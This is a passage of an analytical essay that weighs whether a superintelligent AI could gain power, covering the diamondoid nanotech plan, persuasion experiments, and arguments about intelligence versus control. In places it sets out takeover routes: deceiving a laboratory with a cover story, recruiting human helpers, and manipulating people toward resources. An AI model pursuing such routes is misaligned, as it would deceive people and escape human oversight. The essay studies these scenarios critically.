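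In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, so two falling apples should move towards each other. For 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, this force alone would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre towards the other. (titotal gives a distance ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but no webcam could detect either.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To a machine that had seen nothing else, two apples falling side by side would look like evidence against Newton's theory.

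Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two objects in 1798. He needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal points out that nobody runs such an experiment by accident, and that hours of ordinary video are no substitute for it.

The machine could also choose simpler explanations, such as that the ground pulls on things or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To arrive at gravity, it would have to suppose that an unseen object, some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, was below the picture. titotal asks readers how a superintelligence might deduce relativity from two pictures, one of an apple and one of some blades of grass, then reveals at the end that both are computer graphics made with software that contains no theory of gravity.

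Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he only said the machine would think of general relativity, not that it would believe it. The accelerating spaceship is close to the thought that started Einstein on the theory, so a machine that considered it carefully might arrive at the theory too. But the machine would have no reason to prefer general relativity to many other ideas, so the theory wouldn't be much use to it for building anything. Astronomers gave people a reason to prefer it by tracking a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse.

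### Proteins by post

An AI with an internet connection can look up general relativity, so the interesting cases are things nobody has written down. The proponents' favourite example is nanotechnology. The Singularity Institute's old scenario, in which FedEx delivers a parcel of proteins, reappears at the end of *That Alien Message*, where an unsuspecting alien mixes the contents of some vials and creates the first nanomachines. In 2022 Yudkowsky offered much the same plan as a lower bound on what a hostile AI could do. In his version, the proteins form a tiny factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that spread on the wind, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once.

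The physicist who had analysed the apple also went through this plan, asking whether a machine could get each step right within the first few tries and with almost no experiments. The physicist thought that deceiving a laboratory would be easy enough but that designing the factory would be very hard. The designer would have to predict both the shape of a protein and how it will respond to electrical signals and to everything around it, using uncertain models built on other uncertain models. The physicist's own guess, for this plan alone, was a more than 99% chance that at least one step would fail the test.

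The difficulty with the models is partly the computing time they need. Nobody can do the exact quantum calculation, so physicists use approximations, and the good ones are slow. If a rough method takes a minute on a supercomputer for a material with 100 electrons, it would take about 16 hours for 1,000. A more accurate method would take 100 minutes for 100 electrons and nearly two years for 1,000. In tests published in 2006, an accurate method was still off by about 8% on one basic electrical property of diamond, which is among the simplest materials. A superintelligence might find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they can get.

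In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project to build things out of diamond, atom by atom, and aimed to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. They and their colleagues calculated in detail how a microscopic tool could set down a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham then tried to do the experiments, but gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface was so hard to image that the researchers couldn't have told whether the atoms had landed in the right place. They switched to silicon, where they managed to flip atoms back and forth. The case illustrates Kelly's point well, because years of careful theory hadn't revealed a problem that the researchers ran into within months of starting experiments.

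Some readers answered that a hostile AI wouldn't need diamond, because highly engineered bacteria could serve the same purpose. This is a reasonable point about the danger, but it retreats from the original claim, which presented the diamond plan as the least a superintelligence could do and therefore depends on that plan working.

Others said that the machine could run the experiments it needed. The physicist agrees, and thinks that needing experiments changes the danger a good deal. A plan that works the first time might take days, but one that needs a laboratory takes much longer, and someone has to rent the building, hire the staff and invent a cover story. Each failed trial gives people another chance to notice.

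### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of what Kelly says but still expects enormous progress. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which shares only its title with the skeptical chapter on Kurzweil, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that it would still run into limits, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

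He borrows a way of thinking from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots don't help. In the same way, he suggests asking what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. His list has five items:

- The outside world is slow. Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but can't choose between them, and superintelligent ones might do little better except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
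- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- People impose constraints, from the rules on clinical trials to their own reluctance to change their habits.
- The laws of physics are fixed.

The first two are almost exactly Kelly's arguments. But Kelly treats the slow parts of science as a constant limit, while Amodei expects them to hold intelligence back heavily at first and then expects it to gradually find ways around several of them. A clever enough researcher might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or persuade a government to improve its system of clinical trials.

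His forecast for biology rests on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time. Some also came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

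This suggests a different reading of the speed-up formula. If thinking becomes 100 times faster and experiments take as long as before, research speeds up tenfold only if thinking originally took up 91% of the time. Thinking could take up that much even in a science where people spend their days growing cells. If the data had existed for 25 years and nobody had the right idea, most of those years count as thinking time, even though nobody was thinking about the problem.

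CRISPR is a somewhat less clear case. Researchers noticed the odd repeating DNA in 1987 but didn't report until 2005 that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. By then they had many more viral genomes to compare those stretches with, and they still had years of laboratory work ahead. A genius in 1990 would have lacked some of the evidence. Historians of science would have to judge how many of the 25 years a better mind could have saved, and Amodei's forecast depends heavily on the answer.

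The forecast is that biologists would make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years. Lockwood, who copied out parts of the essay and commented on them, quotes Amodei as open even to a thousand years of progress in that time, but "very skeptical" of a hundred years in one year. Lockwood agrees with him completely, and expects people to see the advances coming long before they arrive. A century of progress in a decade would be astonishingly fast, but still much slower than the scenario Kelly attacked in 2008, in which the machine had a nanodevice within a week.

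### What AI has done in science so far

Protein folding is an obvious test of these ideas because it was a step in that scenario. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for half a century to predict the shape from the chain. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, did so about as accurately as laboratory methods for many proteins. Critics used to ask how a superintelligence could solve this problem without a computer the size of a planet. Yudkowsky has remarked that this objection is less common now, which is a fair point. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating the folding, so it avoids the computation that would have made a full simulation hopeless.

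AlphaFold depended on earlier experiments. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured, often with months or years of work on each, and deposited in a public archive since 1971. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure in the training data. The predictions vary in quality, and researchers still check the ones that matter. But Kelly's remark that thinking about potential data won't yield the correct data needs some qualification, because once the archive was large enough, a program could predict a great many results that nobody had measured.

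Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it should be the field where intelligence alone goes furthest. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that it hasn't released to the public. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Somebody has to check those, and mathematicians read no faster than they did last year. If a model writes a proof in an hour and a referee needs six months to check it, the checking limits progress as slow experiments do in other fields. But a machine can also take over the checking, which it can't do with the growth of a cell.

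The third case falls between the other two. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that some 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside two genes, one for an enzyme of this type and the other for an unidentified protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR. Anthropic says an expert would have needed weeks or months to do this work.

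The agents won more because there were so many of them than because of their insight. If all 950 ran for the whole 21 hours, they worked almost 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. That is far more work than the expert would have done, but the agents finished by the next day. They also needed no new measurements, since other people had already collected the DNA from oceans, soil and elsewhere.

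No one yet knows what the system does. Human scientists carried out all of Anthropic's laboratory experiments. Hindustan Times reports that the early ones suggest the system could be programmable, as CRISPR is. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results don't yet demonstrate gene editing or explain what is happening. The speed-up formula applies here too. If the search would have taken an expert six weeks and the laboratory work takes a year, cutting the search to 21 hours shortens the project from about 407 days to 366, a speed-up of 11%.

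There is also a dispute about who found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing. They had used Claude for three of those years and shared key findings with it, and he worries that Anthropic used those findings to train later models. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists can't see those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Mestre's work played any part.

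Who gets the scientific credit doesn't matter much to the argument about thinkism. If two groups found the same pattern independently, it was there in the databases for anyone able to see it, as Amodei would expect. If the model had already learned the answer from Mestre, we can't use the 21 hours to judge how fast an AI can discover things. The Irish Times notes that Anthropic's scientists didn't publish their precise prompts, so outsiders can't yet tell how much guidance the agents had.

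## Whether greater intelligence gives control over others

An AI that discovered something important would still need people, or machines that people own, to act on it. Proponents often compare humans with other animals to argue that intelligence brings this kind of control. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a typical version: "humans control tigers not because we're stronger, but because we're smarter." Proponents conclude that we may lose control if we stop being the smartest. In his talk, published on Idle Words, Cegłowski replies with examples of animals that clever people failed to control.

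### Two cats and twenty thousand emus

Cegłowski argues that greater intelligence doesn't always give control over others. In his example, Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking could devote his career to studying how cats think, but he still couldn't make an unwilling cat go in. Cegłowski expects the complaint that the example is unfair because Hawking is disabled. He answers that an AI would start out in much the same position, because it would be on a server with no body and would have to talk people into things. He adds that a mind far above ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

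The example of Stephen Hawking being unable to get a cat into a carrier counts against the risk argument only if people are as hard to persuade as cats. Hawking couldn't reason with the cat, but he could have asked one of his nurses or assistants to put it in the carrier. People understand requests, want money and believe lies, so someone with only a keyboard has many more ways to influence them than to influence a cat. Language models have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and Hawking had nothing comparable from cats. But language also helps people resist manipulation, because they can warn each other and question a machine's requests.

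Cegłowski's second example is a burly Einstein with a cat. Einstein can grab the cat, but Cegłowski argues that this is brute force, not intelligence, and that the cat could put up a good fight. He concludes that even an AI with a robot body might struggle to make us do what it wants. This example is weaker, because ordinary owners get cats into carriers every day, often using a towel, and also decide where their cats live and whether they breed. It does show that brilliance in physics is little help in handling cats, which a vet's assistant would probably do better.

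Cegłowski uses the example of emus to argue that even groups of people with modern technology can lose to less intelligent creatures. By his account, motorized army units with machine guns set out to massacre Australia's emus in the 1930s, but the birds adopted guerrilla tactics and won.

The real campaign was much smaller. In November 1932 about 20,000 emus were damaging wheat around Campion in Western Australia, and the government sent a major and two soldiers with two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The birds scattered into small groups when the shooting started. The soldiers mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't catch the emus and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. They withdrew after about a week, returned a few days later and gave up in December. The major claimed 986 kills with 9,860 rounds, which looks suspicious because it is exactly ten rounds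 per bird.

The emus defeated three soldiers with machine guns by dispersing. But the government also paid bounties, and hunters claimed 57,034 of them in six months of 1934. Farmers later relied on long fences, which the emus could not get past. If an AI's first attempt to influence people failed, it might likewise be able to try something else. People can also adapt, though, while the emus could not work out what the Australians would do next.

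### The castaways

Cegłowski's best argument is that the people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of one mind when it is really spread across a civilization. His example is *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about a group of castaways. One of them, the Professor, is a genius who makes a radio out of coconuts, but they still can't build a boat. Cegłowski also says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again. Chollet made the related point that intelligence depends on its situation.

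Grace makes the same point by comparing two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that many generations worked out and passed on, and from banks, shops and telephones that let him cooperate with strangers. Grace says that human-level intelligence without any of this gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

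Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent slightly superhuman weapons are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, among them. She makes an exception for problems that depend on the single best mind. If the hardest mathematical problem anyone can solve is at level 9, the first AI to solve one at level 10 has overtaken all of humanity at that task by being only a little better than the best mathematician.

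The island argument is not a good reason for calm, because AI systems are not going to be stranded. Developers train them on a large part of what civilization has written down, and companies then put them to work, as Anthropic does when it has Claude write its code. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, accepts that groups with technology, rather than lone individuals, have always held most human power. He replies that AI systems could also form groups and make technology.

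AI systems could increase their numbers faster than people can, because software can be copied. Raising and training another person as capable as John von Neumann would take decades, if it were possible at all, whereas a company with enough chips can start a thousand copies of a model in an afternoon. The copies would still be less capable than a society of a thousand people, because they share the same gaps in knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes.

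Grace agrees that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so she doesn't think the island argument makes them less likely to outdo us. But the argument implies that their power depends on how people treat them. Some knowledge exists only in people's habits or the layout of a factory, not on the internet. A person's influence also depends on whether others employ them, pay them and listen to them, and an AI may get none of this. For example, if a company sells its model's work, the company keeps the money.

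In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Vinding complains that people switch between using "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability and using it to mean the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would go no faster and our power stations would produce no more electricity. People could then improve them, but Vinding says that most of our engines and energy technology already reach 15 to 40% of the physical limit on efficiency, so even a perfect machine would be only 2.5 to 6.7 times as efficient.

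Vinding holds that the ability to achieve goals belongs to the whole economy, and that human and artificial minds are only parts of it. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist. Naam's example was Intel, where teams of people use computers to design better chips, which then go into better computers. The economist Glen Weyl similarly says in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has been here for thousands of years.

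These are good reasons to doubt that a clever machine could quickly make the world much richer. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it could gain influence, because influence is relative. Someone who gains control of a company can direct its factories the same day without improving any engines. Vinding responds that it is extremely difficult to imagine any one agent taking control of infrastructure that so many people run together. But that is a claim about how hard it is to gain control, which doesn't depend on how efficient engines are.

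### Intelligence and power

Writers on AI takeover usually define power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* takes this definition from Carlsmith and gives money as an example of power. Power in this sense clearly differs from being good at mathematics, though intelligence might be a way to get it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on this difference in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and divide them into capability (what a system can do) and power. They argue that human power comes from tools and knowledge. Our brains are much like those of people who lived tens of thousands of years ago and had very little control over tigers. If power comes from tools, people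 can keep it by deciding which tools an AI may use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

They also doubt that machines will be vastly more capable than people at most jobs. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan writes that "Most tasks aren't like chess", where people are limited by how much they can calculate and computers have far surpassed them. In his account, writing is limited by the task itself, because there is a limit to how good a page can be, and medical research is limited by what anyone knows.

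*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, rightly points out that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their account of work to superintelligent AI, because they consider the usual concept incoherent. If a system could do every job that matters better than people with tools, including supervising AI, their account would give no reason to expect people to stay in charge. They would answer that nobody has described such a system clearly enough to plan for it.

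The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to distinguish intelligence from power after defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) says that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks leaders are powerful mainly because large numbers of people trust them or accept their authority, and that brilliant scheming has much less to do with it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although Britain grew powerful because it had many people like him. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could have a politician's skills, but he says training a model to write code is a poor way to produce them. He expects automated firms to gain power by outcompeting other firms.

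One reader replied that thousands of copies of one AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's skill with people, while all working towards the same goals. Power among humans is spread out partly because those talents rarely occur in one person. This is a fair answer to the point about physicists, but it doesn't explain why anyone would accept the AI's authority.

Grace offers some evidence on how much intelligence helps people. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those with an average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Grace knows of no reason to expect a cleverer party to eventually beat one that starts with more money, more allies and a better reputation.

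Proponents can answer that all humans are nearly equal in intelligence, so comparing us with each other reveals little about a mind far above ours. Grace replies that people differ greatly in some skills, such as chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart. But chess also supports the proponents, because a moderate difference in skill largely determines the result. A lead of only 400 rating points is enough to score about 91% of the available points. A large difference in IQ, by contrast, brings only a modest raise in pay. Chess also gives both players the same pieces, and neither can refuse to play. Evidence about a skill that bears directly on influence would help show which case is closer to AI.

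### How well AI persuades people

Researchers can test persuasion, which is part of "social manipulation", one of Bostrom's six superpowers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, which were online, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

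The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The laypeople in the second row of the table were the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
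| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points. Among those who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance.

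The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders that made more claims had more effect, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones.

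This closely resembles Bostrom's speed superintelligence on a small scale. It also complicates Narayanan's remark about chess. Persuasion by text turned out to be limited partly by how fast a person can find facts and type them, and computers are very good at removing such limits.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective (nearly three times in the paper's first version) is based on these figures, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly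 be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Those in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated.

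### From a donation to obedience

The AI raised three times as much as the canvassers, which a charity would welcome, but it persuaded only about six more people in every hundred to give anything. Much of its advantage came from larger gifts by people who gave. The most anyone could lose was a pound they had just received, and the money went to a cause that few people object to.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They had already objected to tests in which people who agree lose nothing or only give a small amount to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. The new experiments refute the view that expert humans would do about as well as AI in a text debate, but Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction is still untested.

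An average effect is also very different from control over a particular person. Suppose a plan needs five particular officials to cooperate, and an AI has a 48% chance of persuading each of them, independently. The chance that all five agree is about one in forty. An AI that needs any one helper has a much easier task. If it approaches 100 people and has a 1% chance with each, the chance that at least one agrees is 63%. Software can hold all those conversations at once, as proponents rightly point out. But even if the AI finds a helper, up to 99 people will have refused, and any of them may tell someone what it asked for.

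The experiments involved strangers who had agreed to take part and had no reason to be on their guard. A bank clerk who gets an odd request can call a colleague or look up the rules. The AI may also be unable to reach the clerk, because many communication systems check who is using them, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. But hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, often about things that matter to them, and nobody has measured whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

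People who control others for long seldom rely on persuasion alone. Stalin, for example, had a secret police, and employers pay their workers. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems own nothing and can't vote, but plead their case as an oppressed minority so movingly that people are always tempted to give them power. In that world, persuasion matters mainly as a way to get other means of control. An AI that already had a budget could hire people, and its influence would then depend more on how much its owners let it spend than on how well it argued.
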